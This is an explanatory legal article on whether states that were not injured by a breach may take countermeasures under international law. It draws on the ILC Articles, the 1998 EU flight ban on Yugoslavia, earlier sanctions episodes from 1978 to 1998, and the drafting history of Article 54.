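# Collective countermeasures by non-injured states under international law

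## How states enforce international law against each other

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law excuses because it responds to another state's breach and aims to end it. States use countermeasures because no authority reliably enforces the law for them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, hears a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto action by the Council. A state that has suffered the breach, called the injured state, may take countermeasures. It is much less clear whether a state that was not injured may also take them, to help a victim elsewhere or to uphold a rule that all states share. Lawyers call this a third-party, collective or general-interest countermeasure.

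The usual starting point is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (ILC Articles). The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of lawyers that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law, adopted them in 2001. The Assembly annexed them to a resolution that December (International Law Commission, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). The ILC Articles are not a treaty and do not bind states by themselves, but international tribunals rely on many of them as a statement of customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as law.

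### One breach and three reactions

In early 1998 Serbian security forces attacked ethnic Albanians who sought independence for Kosovo, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The attacks killed an estimated 80 civilians, including women and children, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves Arms Embargo on Yugoslavia*. The victims were Yugoslavia's own people, so the breach of their human rights did not directly harm any foreign state. Foreign states still reacted, and their reactions over the next year fell into three legal classes.

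The mildest response was to withdraw favours. On 19 March 1998 the European Union agreed to suspend export credit and to refuse visas to Serbian officials with security duties in Kosovo, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1998). Unless a treaty provides otherwise, no state owes another cheap credit or entry for its officials. An unfriendly act that breaks no obligation is called retorsion. The International Law Commission's official commentary on the ILC Articles (2007) gives as other examples limits on diplomatic contact, various embargoes and the end of voluntary aid programmes. Cutting aid is perhaps the plainest case, because a donor that gives voluntarily can stop for any reason. If the donor had promised the money in a treaty, the same cut would be a breach and would need an excuse. Whether an act is retorsion therefore depends on whether it breaks an obligation, not on how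 harsh it is.

The second reaction did break treaty promises. In September 1998, *Council Regulation (EC) No 1901/98* (Council of the European Union, 1998) banned Yugoslav airlines from flying to the EU. Britain's 1959 air services treaty with Yugoslavia required either side to give twelve months' notice before suspending landing rights. Germany, France and most other members stopped the state airline JAT's flights at once, although most of them had similar treaties. Britain told Belgrade that JAT could keep its seven weekly flights for another year. Butler (1998) reported in *Britain blocks air sanctions on Serbia* that the British government could not "tear up" the agreement, and that a spokeswoman asked how Britain could hold Belgrade to its legal obligations while neglecting its own.

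That position lasted less than a week. After protests from its EU partners and a leaked memorandum in which the Foreign Office questioned the legality of the sanctions, Britain immediately banned all Yugoslav flights. According to Butler (1998), in *Cook in Kosovo climbdown*, the Foreign Office now held that the humanitarian situation in Kosovo outweighed the duty to honour the treaty. Britain had set aside an obligation toward Yugoslavia in response to Yugoslavia's breach of a different obligation. Under Article 22 of the ILC Articles, such an act is not wrongful if it qualifies as a countermeasure. It is doubtful that the flight ban could qualify, because Britain was not the victim of Yugoslavia's breach.

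In March 1999 NATO began to bomb Yugoslavia. The bombing cannot qualify as a countermeasure, because Article 50 rules out the use of force. A state that uses force must justify it under the UN Charter, which allows self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. The legality of the air campaign is therefore a separate question from the legality of third-party countermeasures. The dispute over those countermeasures concerns the flight ban, which was peaceful but contrary to a treaty.

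### The injured state

Who may take countermeasures depends first on who counts as injured. Article 42 defines the injured state narrowly, and it recognises three forms of injury:

1. The violator owed the obligation to that state individually. Bilateral treaties are the obvious source, but multilateral ones can work the same way. The duty to protect an embassy comes from a convention with many parties, yet the host state owes it to the particular state whose embassy it is.
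2. The violator owed the obligation to a group of states, or to all states, and the breach "specially affects" one of them. If a state pollutes the high seas in breach of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, every party has an interest in the matter, but the coastal state with toxic residue on its beaches is injured.
3. The obligation is interdependent, meaning that each party keeps it only because the others do, and the breach radically changes the position of all of them. The standard example is a disarmament treaty. If one party rearms in secret, every other party is injured, including those that can show no damage at all.

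The third form is important for any treaty of mutual restraint because it makes every member an injured state, with the ordinary right to take countermeasures. The International Law Commission wanted to keep it narrow. Even under a disarmament treaty, a late report or minor lapse will not normally undermine the other members' performance, and then the third form does not apply. The Commission also warned against extending it to human rights or environmental treaties, where a state's obligations do not depend on whether other states comply. For example, a state is still bound not to torture when another state does.

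An injured party to an interdependent treaty can also respond to a material breach by suspending or terminating the treaty itself under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It can do so in its relations with all the parties, not only the violator. This remedy is easy to confuse with a countermeasure, but suspension temporarily lifts the treaty obligation, while a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force and excuses a temporary failure to perform it. A countermeasure can also affect a different treaty from the one the violator broke.

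### The non-injured state

Some obligations protect an interest that states hold in common, and a breach may injure no state, as in Kosovo. Article 48 covers two kinds of these obligations. An obligation *erga omnes* ("toward all") binds a state toward the international community as a whole. The ICJ introduced the idea in its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, giving aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. An obligation *erga omnes partes* binds a state toward all the parties to a treaty that protects a collective interest of the group, such as a regional human rights system or a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The ILC Articles use neither Latin term, partly because readers had confused the two, but courts and scholars often use both.

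Any state to which the violator owes such an obligation may invoke the violator's responsibility, alone or with others. Invoking responsibility means making a formal claim or bringing a lawsuit. This requires an entitlement, which Article 48 provides, whereas any state is free to criticise and protest. A non-injured state may demand that the breach stop and, where circumstances require, that the violator give assurances against repetition. It may also demand reparation, but only in the interest of the injured state or of the people whom the obligation protects. The International Law Commission admitted that allowing non-injured states to demand reparation went somewhat beyond existing law, but argued that otherwise there might be nobody to claim on the victims' behalf.

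The list is exhaustive, and it does not entitle a non-injured state to anything for itself. The *Wimbledon* case illustrates how such a state's claim differs from an injured state's. Germany had refused the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened to foreign vessels, and several states sued. France, whose national bore the loss, sought and obtained damages. Japan, which had no economic interest in the voyage, asked only for a declaration that Germany had broken the treaty.

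Article 48 does not list countermeasures, and its text leaves open whether non-injured states may take them. The omission can be read as a denial, on the view that a state with such a limited claim should not have the strongest means of pressing it. But it would also seem odd for the law to let a state demand an end to genocide and then forbid it to suspend flights when the demand fails.

### The conditions for a lawful countermeasure

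Articles 49 to 53 regulate countermeasures by injured states. If non-injured states may also take countermeasures, they would presumably have to meet at least the same conditions. *Countermeasures*, a compilation that sets the Commission's commentary beside later court decisions, shows how tribunals have applied these articles.

The target state must first have actually committed a breach, and a sincere belief that it did is not enough. The commentary says that a state that takes countermeasures on its own reading of the facts "acts at its peril". In *Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008), Mexico defended a tax that harmed a foreign investor as a countermeasure against alleged earlier American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no power to decide whether it had broken the agreement, and the defence failed because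 no breach was proven.

States may use countermeasures only to induce the violator to stop and make reparation, not to punish it. Tribunals look behind a government's stated purpose. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), a dispute over a Mexican tax, the arbitrators examined the facts and found that Mexico had not adopted the tax to make the United States comply with its obligations.

A state may take countermeasures only against the state that broke international law. If a countermeasure also breaches an obligation owed to a third state, the original violation does not excuse that breach, and the third state can complain of it. Someone who suffers only incidental losses, such as a company that goes bankrupt because two governments have suspended a trade agreement, normally has no claim unless the law gives them rights of their own.

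Because countermeasures are meant to restore lawful relations, a state should, as far as possible, choose ones it can reverse. A flight ban is easy to reverse. The EU later lifted its ban on JAT, and the airline prepared to resume its European routes, Salinger reported for FlightGlobal. The duty is not absolute, since some effects cannot be undone, but irreparable damage to the target would look like punishment.

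Proportionality, required by Article 51, is probably the hardest condition to apply. The countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. It need not be in kind, although a response in the same field is easier to defend. In the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration of 1978, France had refused to let an American airline change to an aircraft of a different size in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the suspension, although it was the costlier measure, because it weighed the principle at stake for American air transport policy as well as the money. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary had unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The ICJ held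 the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury suffered, but a non-injured state has suffered none. One could measure its response against the victims' injury instead. Even then, if thirty states each take a measure that is proportionate by itself, the combined effect may be excessive, and Article 51 has no rule for assessing the measures together.

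Before it acts, the injured state must also call on the violator to comply, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer for urgent measures needed to preserve its rights. The commentary gives the example of temporarily freezing assets that the violator could otherwise withdraw from foreign banks within a very short time. Countermeasures must stop if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, provided that the violator cooperates in good faith. Under Article 53, they must end as soon as the violator has fully complied.

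Some obligations lie beyond the reach of countermeasures however grave the breach. Article 50 lists:

- the ban on the threat or use of force;
- obligations that protect fundamental human rights;
- humanitarian rules against reprisals, such as those that protect prisoners of war;
- other peremptory norms, that is, rules from which states cannot depart even by treaty;
- any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states;
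- the inviolability of diplomats, consuls, and their premises and archives.

The last two keep open the channels through which the states might settle their dispute. According to the commentary, if governments could seize diplomats as a countermeasure, embassy staff everywhere would be "resident hostages". States can add to the list by agreement. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for instance, have agreed to suspend trade concessions over a breach of WTO rules only with the organisation's authorisation. Article 55 gives such special arrangements priority over the general rules.

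If a countermeasure fails to meet even one of the legal conditions, it does not excuse the state that took it. That state was still bound by the treaty obligation it suspended, so it has committed a wrongful act of its own and may owe reparation to the state it meant to discipline. The original violator becomes an injured state with respect to the failed countermeasure and can respond in turn.

### Proving a right that no treaty contains

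Articles 49 to 53 mention only the injured state. Britain's flight ban broke a treaty in force, so anyone who defends it as a countermeasure has to point to a rule that permits it. No general treaty contains such a rule, so they have to look for one in customary law.

A customary rule requires a general practice of states and their acceptance of that practice as law, known as *opinio juris*. According to the ILC's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (United Nations, 2018), the practice must be sufficiently widespread, representative and consistent. Not every state has to take part. There is no fixed period, but some time must pass because there is no "instant custom". For *opinio juris*, states must act from a sense of legal right or obligation. If they act only from political expediency, their conduct creates no rule, however often they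 repeat it.

Each element needs its own proof, and the flight ban shows why this is hard. It looks like strong evidence of practice, because a group of states openly disregarded binding treaties in response to human rights violations. The reasons they gave are weaker evidence that they believed they had a legal right to do so. Britain announced that President Milosevic had "forfeited the right" to the twelve months' notice, which sounds like a legal argument, but it said so "on moral and political grounds". An unnamed German official told Butler that JAT would probably sue and that "for us it is a political decision". The official added that EU decisions seemed more binding than bilateral treaties, which is a legal argument, but not one about countermeasures. An anonymous remark to a newspaper is weak evidence of a state's legal views, but neither government plainly claimed a right to take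 countermeasures on behalf of Kosovo's Albanians.

The reactions of other states also count. A state's silence can amount to acceptance if it knew of the practice, was able to respond and had reason to, especially where the practice harmed its interests. Protest is evidence against the rule. Votes on UN resolutions can also be evidence of what states accept as law, though the resolutions cannot create custom by themselves. These reactions matter here because the states that impose sanctions and the states that suffer them are often different groups, and a practice confined to the first group, over the objections of the second, would hardly be representative.

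Chatham House, a London policy institute, regards it as unsettled whether non-injured states may take countermeasures. It argues that a new customary rule cannot be presumed when the evidence is inconclusive, especially if the rule would encroach on the rights of other states. It also notes that governments seldom call their measures countermeasures, preferring words such as "sanctions" that have no fixed legal meaning.

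### Why the Security Council does not settle the matter

The difficulty would largely disappear if the Security Council dealt with every serious breach. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can find that a situation threatens the peace and order all UN members to impose sanctions. A state that carries out such an order does not need to justify its action as a countermeasure, because Charter obligations prevail over other treaties. In March 1998, the Security Council used this power to impose an arms embargo on Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The EU added a flight ban on its own authority, so it had to justify the ban in some other way.

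Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a Security Council resolution of this kind to protect itself or a friendly state. By 7 April 2026 they had cast 320 vetoes, blocking 265 proposals (*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present*, 2026). Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most in any year since 1986 (Security Council Report, *April 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). In 2025 the United States cast two vetoes over the war in Gaza and Russia cast two over Ukraine (Security Council Report, 2026). On 7 April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that had eleven votes in favour (UN News, *Security Council*, 2026).

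Governments draw opposite conclusions from this. Opponents of third-party countermeasures, whose objections Chatham House summarises, fear that groups of states would escalate conflicts and bypass the Security Council, the one body with a mandate to act for everyone. Supporters argue that international law has few collective means of enforcement. Without such countermeasures, they say, outside states could apply little peaceful pressure beyond retorsion, and a permanent member or its ally would have little to fear. Both arguments concern what the law ought to be. Under existing law, a vetoed draft resolution neither permits nor forbids anything, and many treaty breaches never threaten the peace. The rule that countermeasures must stop while a court considers the dispute also does not apply to the Security Council, because the commentary excludes political bodies from it.

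In 2001, after a contested drafting process, the ILC chose a saving clause, a provision that leaves a question undecided. Under Article 54, the chapter on countermeasures "does not prejudice the right" of a state entitled under Article 48 "to take lawful measures" against the violator. The drafters deliberately wrote "lawful measures" instead of "countermeasures." The clause certainly covers retorsion, which is lawful by definition. It covers countermeasures by non-injured states only if those are lawful too, which is the point in dispute. In the commentary reprinted in *Countermeasures*, the ILC found "no clearly recognized entitlement" to such measures at the time and left the matter to the further development of international law. It remains unsettled whether state practice, before 2001 or since, has given non-injured states a right to suspend their own obligations toward the violator,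 or whether they must still confine themselves to claims and retorsion.

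## The embargoes and flight bans of 1978 to 1998

Discussions of whether a customary right to third-party countermeasures exists usually start with six episodes that the ILC listed in its commentary on Article 54. In each, states cut trade, froze assets or turned away airlines without claiming that the alleged violator had injured them. They were responding to genocide in Uganda, martial law in Poland, apartheid in South Africa, the invasions of the Falkland Islands and Kuwait, and the repression in Kosovo.

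An episode supports a right of non-injured states to take countermeasures only if the target had broken an obligation owed to states in common and the response broke an obligation toward the target. No other rule should excuse the response, and the states that acted should have believed that the law allowed it. None of the six episodes clearly meets all of these conditions, and they fall short in different ways.

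### Uganda and South Africa

In October 1978 the US Congress declared that Idi Amin's government had committed genocide against Ugandans, and banned all imports from Uganda and exports of goods and technology to the country. Both countries were parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade treaty that preceded the WTO and forbids most bans of this kind. According to Katselli Proukaki's *The Problem of Enforcement in International Law*, Congress chose trade because coffee exports, particularly to the United States, were Uganda's main source of foreign capital, while Ugandan coffee made up only 7% of American coffee imports.

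The Carter administration had been reluctant. Douglas Bennet, an assistant secretary of state, had argued that boycotts were "not consistent with the principles" of GATT, and that setting them aside would weaken the protection they gave American trade. When the embargo came anyway, the government pointed to the genocide rather than to GATT's security exception, which lets a party depart from the treaty to protect its essential security interests.

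The embargo is hard to dismiss as retorsion because the administration itself thought that boycotts conflicted with the treaty. But nothing in Bennet's statement suggests that Uganda's crimes would excuse the conflict. Congress came closer to claiming a right when it found that Amin's conduct permitted "an exceptional response by the United States", although it did not specify whether it meant legally or morally.

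The European Community, the EU's forerunner, was more cautious. It owed Uganda development aid under the Lomé Convention, a treaty with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, and its officials repeatedly pointed out that the convention had no clause for suspending aid over human rights. Uganda nevertheless received only 5% of the aid due to it. Katselli Proukaki counts this as another third-party countermeasure, but it seems poor evidence of a legal right, because the Community acknowledged its obligation and then largely failed to perform it. Most African governments stayed silent about Amin's atrocities and feared that the United States might one day put similar economic pressure on them, so their silence can hardly count as approval of the embargo.

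Congress overrode the executive more openly in the case of South Africa. African and Asian states had embargoed the country since the 1960s. After the apartheid government declared a state of emergency in 1985, the Security Council recommended certain economic boycotts but did not order them. In October 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. Among other things, the act ended South African Airways' right to land in the United States.

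A 1947 air services treaty between the United States and South Africa allowed either country to withdraw after requesting consultations and giving a year's notice. The United States announced that it would terminate the treaty and, several days later, revoked South African Airways' permit. According to the commentary reprinted in *Countermeasures*, the United States justified the measure as a way to encourage South Africa "to adopt reforms leading to the establishment of a non-racial democracy". Congress tied the end of the sanctions to specific steps, including the release of Nelson Mandela and the repeal of the state of emergency. The measure therefore met the requirement that a countermeasure aim to change the target state's conduct.

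The administration had warned Congress, however, that cutting the flights would violate the treaty and that the United States might have to pay damages after an arbitration. South African Airways sued in an American federal court and lost. The judges held that Congress had intended the ban to take effect at once and to prevail over the treaty. The ruling settled the matter in American law but left open whether the United States had wronged South Africa under international law, because a state cannot release itself from a treaty by passing a statute.

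### Poland and the Soviet Union

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law, then suppressed demonstrations and detained many dissidents. The United States withdrew landing rights from the Polish airline LOT and, because it held Moscow responsible for the crackdown, from the Soviet airline Aeroflot. According to the ILC, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria also suspended LOT's rights, and the governments disregarded the suspension procedures in their treaties.

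It is doubtful that the Aeroflot ban broke a treaty. The American-Soviet air agreement of 1966 required six months' notice, but the two governments had settled the number of flights in separate agreements, the last of which expired in 1979. The United States argued that Aeroflot had since been flying only with American permission, which could be withdrawn at any time. Katselli Proukaki replies that the airline's permit in effect extended the treaty arrangement. If the American view is correct, the ban was retorsion and has no bearing on countermeasures.

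The ban on LOT is a better example. The air agreement with Poland required consultation and twelve months' notice, and it allowed immediate suspension only on narrow grounds unrelated to human rights. The United States answered that, given "exceedingly serious world events", the president had "ample authority" to suspend such an agreement whether or not its terms allowed it. This legal claim appears to concern the president's powers under American law, and it does not assert that Poland's breach gave other states a right to respond.

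Poland's breach is hard to identify. Western governments cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on security and human rights in Europe, neither of which is a binding treaty. Poland may have owed all states a duty to respect some of the rights at stake, such as liberty and a fair trial, but probably not trade union rights. France called the crackdown an internal Polish matter. Dawidowicz's *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* lists suspended air treaties between Poland and the other five states that the ILC named, but none with France. The ILC may have been wrong to include France.

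### Argentina and Iraq

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, there was little doubt that it had breached international law and that Britain was the injured state. Britain asked other states for help. The European Community suspended all imports from Argentina, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand also adopted trade sanctions. The import bans conflicted with GATT's general rule against such restrictions. The European ban also set aside two agreements with Argentina, one on textiles that required three months' notice and one on mutton and lamb that required twelve.

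Argentina protested that the measures violated GATT and the UN Charter, and Spain and Brazil objected to them within GATT. The European Community, Australia and Canada defended them as an exercise of an "inherent right", of which GATT's security exception was only a reflection. If the exception applied, the bans did not violate GATT and needed no other justification. But according to the ILC, the exception did not cover the textile and meat agreements, so the Community still had to justify suspending those.

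Commentators disagree over what the "inherent right" was. The UN Charter uses the same phrase for self-defence, including the collective self-defence of a state that has been attacked. Kuyper and Zoller, two of the lawyers Katselli Proukaki discusses, therefore thought the Community was helping Britain defend itself by economic means. Katselli Proukaki objects that nobody expressly mentioned collective self-defence in the GATT debates. She attributes to Dawidowicz the view that the phrase referred to a customary right to third-party countermeasures.

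Belgium took the clearest position, affirming in the Security Council that individual states may take peaceful coercive measures outside the UN framework when another state gravely breaches the Charter. Among the other Community members, Denmark objected to using trade powers for political ends and applied the ban through its own law, while Ireland and Italy declined to apply it.

The United States suspended military exports and export credits, and later argued that it had "no legal obligation to keep up the benefits" it withdrew, which would make its measures retorsion. Many members of the Organization of American States condemned both the American and the European measures. Katselli Proukaki attributes this to their support for Argentina's claim to the islands, not to any general objection to third-party countermeasures. That reading seems generous, because they also complained that the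 Security Council had not authorised the measures.

The United States froze Iraqi assets and banned trade with Iraq on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. The members of the European Community agreed on 4 August to stop oil imports and freeze assets, and Japan and Switzerland also froze Iraqi assets. On 6 August the Security Council ordered all UN members to impose sanctions, and states then needed no separate justification for theirs. States had acted unilaterally for four days, and the Community's trade ban took effect only after the order.

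The ILC names no treaty that these measures broke. Katselli Proukaki relies mainly on the asset freezes, which she regards as unlawful interference with a foreign state's property unless something excuses them. Because the governments did not invoke collective self-defence, she infers that they were exercising a right to third-party countermeasures. This does not follow, because a government that expects a binding Security Council order within days has little reason to announce any legal ground.

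The responses to the two invasions are also weaker as precedents because Britain had asked for help and Kuwait had consented to the measures against Iraq. The ILC observed that wherever one state was identifiably the main victim, others had acted at its request and on its behalf. It compared this with collective self-defence, which is lawful only if the attacked state asks for it. The measures against Argentina and Iraq may therefore support a right to assist an injured state that wants help, but they do not establish that other states may act when a government abuses its own population and there is no injured state to ask for help.

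### Yugoslavia

In 1998, Russia opposed adding economic sanctions to the UN arms embargo over Kosovo, so the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan adopted measures on their own authority. The EU froze Yugoslav government funds before it imposed its flight ban. Dawidowicz lists twelve suspended air agreements with Yugoslavia, more than with any other target. Yugoslavia protested that the flight bans were "unlawful, unilateral and an example of the policy of discrimination".

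### When governments chose another legal ground

The ILC treated two similar episodes separately from the six because the governments had relied on a different doctrine. Under the law of treaties, a state may sometimes withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change in the circumstances on which it was based. The Netherlands used this argument against Suriname, its former colony. After Suriname's military government cracked down on the opposition in December 1982, the Dutch suspended a treaty that entitled Suriname to development aid. The treaty had no suspension clause, but the Dutch government argued that the human rights violations had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

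The European Community argued the same way in 1991, when war broke out in Yugoslavia. It suspended a cooperation agreement that required six months' notice, and Yugoslav goods lost their reduced tariffs. An importer of Yugoslav wine challenged the suspension, but the European Court of Justice upheld it in *Racke* (1998), reasoning that peace in Yugoslavia had been essential to the parties' consent.

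Katselli Proukaki finds this unconvincing. It is hard to prove that the fighting radically changed what the Community had to do under a trade agreement, and if every humanitarian crisis counted as a fundamental change of circumstances, states would never need countermeasures. She may well be right about the doctrine, but the two episodes show that European governments could produce a legal argument for setting aside a treaty when they thought they needed one, and that they did not rely on third-party countermeasures.

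### Can conduct prove legal belief?

The ILC considered the practice sparse, but later surveys found much more of it. Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice*, argues that in 2001 there were already far more instances than the ILC's examples. Katselli Proukaki's survey has thirty-three entries, from Britain's seizure of American slave ships in the nineteenth century to a European court ruling of 2008.

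Some of her additions are strong. When the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, West Germany was among the states that suspended Aeroflot's flights despite suffering no direct injury, and it acknowledged that its air treaty did not provide for this. Other entries are much weaker. They include a freeze of Nigerian assets that European governments agreed on in 1995 but never carried out, and refusals to extradite suspects who might face torture or execution, although the requesting state had not yet broken any obligation. The number of entries therefore overstates the amount of practice.

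Even a larger body of practice would not settle what states believed the law allowed. Dawidowicz concedes that states rarely explain which legal ground they are relying on, and that the same conduct may fit retorsion, self-defence, treaty suspension or a security exception. An extreme case arose in the early 1980s, when the United States cut Nicaragua's sugar quota. Nicaragua complained under GATT, and the United States invoked no exception, insisting only that its action "was fully justified in the context in which it was taken". The GATT panel upheld Nicaragua's complaint.

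Three scholars who have studied the practice closely nevertheless conclude that a customary right exists. Christian Tams presumes that states act on a legal conviction unless specific evidence shows otherwise. A political motive does not defeat the presumption, because a government may choose a measure for political reasons and also believe it is lawful. Katselli Proukaki sees states' readiness to break treaties over grave violations as evidence of both practice and legal conviction. She thinks economic or strategic interests often explain states' restraint better than legal doubts do.

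Dawidowicz (2015) argues in *Third-party countermeasures* that when states broke obligations in order to enforce fundamental rules, only third-party countermeasures can explain their conduct in legal terms, because no other justification was available. In his view, governments avoid the term because coercion is diplomatically sensitive. His main recent example is Syria. In September 2012, sixty states welcomed the sanctions against the Syrian government and called on all states to freeze the central bank's assets.

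The ICJ has sometimes inferred states' legal beliefs from their conduct. It did so in *Nicaragua v. Colombia* (2023), a dispute over the continental shelf, although it accepted that states might have acted partly for other reasons. But the practice in that case was widespread, uniform and long-standing.

Critics of the inference reply that ambiguous practice cannot prove its own legality, and that deriving states' legal beliefs from that practice counts the same evidence twice. Double counting may do little harm when the conduct has only one plausible explanation, but sanctions usually have several. Governments tend to present them as instruments of foreign policy, which fits retorsion at least as well as countermeasures.

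A government may also stay silent deliberately, because it wants to break a treaty once without giving every other government a right to do the same. It can appeal to morality or the national interest instead of making a legal claim. If lawyers infer the claim anyway, they turn an exception into a general rule that the government may never have wanted. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ considered whether states had acquired a right to support an opposition movement inside another country. The United States had justified its conduct on policy grounds without asserting a new legal right, and the Court found no such right in customary international law.

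The dispute is sharpest over states whose statements conflict with their conduct. Dawidowicz admits that the United States and Britain opposed third-party countermeasures in the UN's legal committee although both had repeatedly used them. He attributes the contradiction to the complex interplay of law and politics and gives more weight to their conduct than to their statements. Critics can answer that these two states had declined to accept the rule as law.

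### The flight ban as a test

The EU's 1998 flight ban is a useful test of the two arguments because it left an unusually full record of what governments believed. The objection that sanctions are ambiguous is weaker here than in most of the other cases. The ban overrode notice periods in binding treaties, so it was not retorsion. GATT's security exception does not apply to bilateral air agreements, and no injured state had asked for help. Eliminating the alternatives, as Dawidowicz does, seems to leave third-party countermeasures as the only justification.

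But this reasoning assumes that the governments had a legal justification. They may have knowingly broken their treaties for reasons they considered good enough. In that case, the ban was a wrongful act and is not evidence of a right to countermeasures.

Britain's record suggests the same. In the leaked memorandum, the government denied that it had any right to take "reprisals", an older word for countermeasures, because the abuses in Kosovo did not directly affect EU members. This denial is the kind of contrary evidence that rebuts Tams's presumption. After Britain reversed its position, Foreign Secretary Robin Cook wrote to a parliamentary committee that there had been "always a balance to be struck" between Britain's legal obligation under the air treaty and the need to make Milosevic comply with his own obligations.

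One can read the letter as describing a countermeasure, because the treaty remained in force and Britain set it aside to induce Yugoslavia to comply. But the government had rejected the legal argument in the memorandum, and Cook again justified the decision on moral and political grounds. Even Katselli Proukaki concludes that Britain apparently did not believe in a right to take such countermeasures, although she finds this hard to reconcile with its freeze of Yugoslav assets.

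Greece also cited its air treaty with Yugoslavia to explain why it did not apply the ban immediately. Both governments had another reason to give way: EU regulations bind member states, and Britain faced possible proceedings before the European Court of Justice if it refused. A reluctant government could therefore enforce the ban without taking any view on countermeasures. But EU law could not justify the ban toward Yugoslavia, which had never agreed to that law.

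The best evidence for a legal right comes from Belgium. The Yugoslav airline JAT challenged the ban in Brussels, and in June 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled against the airline. The court reasoned that the measures responded to an earlier violation of international law, which authorised countermeasures. It also found that the measures were not absolutely prohibited, were proportionate and followed a demand that Yugoslavia stop. The ruling is an express statement of law by an organ of a state that had imposed the ban, and it is consistent with Belgium's earlier position over the Falklands. But none of these grounds explains why Belgium could take countermeasures when it was not the injured state.

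The inference thus fails for Britain, and it is unnecessary for Belgium because a court stated the legal ground. It matters most for members such as France and Germany, which broke their air treaties without publicly claiming a right to countermeasures. Tams's presumption would count their conduct as evidence of legal belief. The British case is a good reason for caution, because Britain's conduct looked the same as its partners' once it enforced the ban. Only the memorandum and Cook's explanations showed that the government had not been relying on a legal right.

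## Article 54 and the draft it replaced

In 1998, while Britain hesitated over the Yugoslav flight ban, the ILC was revising a 1996 draft that would have made the ban fairly easy to defend. The draft treated a state's human rights violations as an injury to every other state bound by the same rules. By 2001 the ILC had given up this approach, tried a narrower permission for non-injured states and withdrawn that as well. Both sides in the present dispute rely on this history. Supporters of third-party countermeasures argue that a few governments blocked a rule that most others would have accepted, while opponents reply that governments considered the rule and rejected it.

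### International crimes

In 1949 the International Law Commission chose state responsibility as a topic to codify. Its first attempt, on injuries to foreigners, deadlocked, and in 1963 it appointed the Italian lawyer Roberto Ago as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts on a topic. Ago believed that some obligations protect the whole international community and that the law should treat their breach differently from a missed payment under a trade agreement. Draft Article 19 of 1976 therefore separated "international crimes" from ordinary breaches, which it called delicts. Its examples included aggression, genocide, apartheid and massive pollution of the seas. A state could commit such a crime whether or not anyone could prosecute an official for it.

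According to Dawidowicz, Ago thought that under the law of the 1970s the enforcement of these obligations belonged to the organised international community, above all the Security Council. Ago did not conclude that individual states could enforce them by countermeasures.

The complete draft of 1996 went much further. Article 40 treated all other states as injured by an international crime, and Article 47 allowed injured states to take countermeasures. Article 40's definition of injury also extended well beyond crimes. In the International Law Commission's debates of 2000, one speaker complained that the two articles together let third states respond to any breach of individual human rights, and called this "wholly untenable". In principle, a single unlawful detention could have exposed a state to countermeasures from any other state.

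The 1996 draft contained two safeguards that the ILC later removed. As Tams (2002) explains in *All's Well That Ends Well*, it would have let a state facing countermeasures start dispute settlement proceedings without the other side's consent, and it prohibited extreme economic or political coercion. The ILC decided to leave dispute settlement out of the articles altogether. It dropped the ban on extreme coercion because it found that practice did not support it and that the proportionality requirement gave the target enough protection. When governments considered third-party countermeasures in 2000, the text by then no longer gave the target access to a tribunal.

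### The two permissions of 2000

James Crawford, who became special rapporteur in 1997, dropped the word "crime" and narrowed the definition of injury. He separated injured states from states that have only a legal interest in the obligation, a distinction that survives in Articles 42 and 48. This was a clear improvement, but it meant that most states no longer counted as injured by a distant atrocity. The draft had needed no separate rule on third-party countermeasures while every state counted as injured. Now the ILC had to address in Article 54 whether states that were not injured could still take countermeasures.

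Crawford admitted that existing law gave such measures no clear support, but he recommended allowing them against "a gross and well-attested breach". He thought that rules built for disputes between two states were plainly inadequate for mass atrocities. He also feared that states without a peaceful remedy would come under pressure to intervene by force. Another member of the ILC cited Kosovo, arguing that a workable system of peaceful countermeasures would make a similar intervention less likely. Kosovo is weak support for this argument, because the asset freeze and flight ban of 1998 did not prevent the bombing.

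The ILC sent Crawford's proposals to its drafting committee on 8 August 2000 and took note of a complete set of articles nine days later. Draft Article 54 contained two permissions:

1. A state entitled to invoke the violator's responsibility could take countermeasures at the request and on behalf of an injured state, but only to the extent that the injured state could take them itself.
2. Any state could take countermeasures against a serious breach of an essential obligation owed to the international community as a whole. It had to act "in the interest of the beneficiaries of the obligation breached".

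A third paragraph of the draft required states that acted together to cooperate so that their measures met the ordinary conditions for countermeasures. This at least partly addressed the worry that several states' responses, each proportionate on its own, might be excessive in total.

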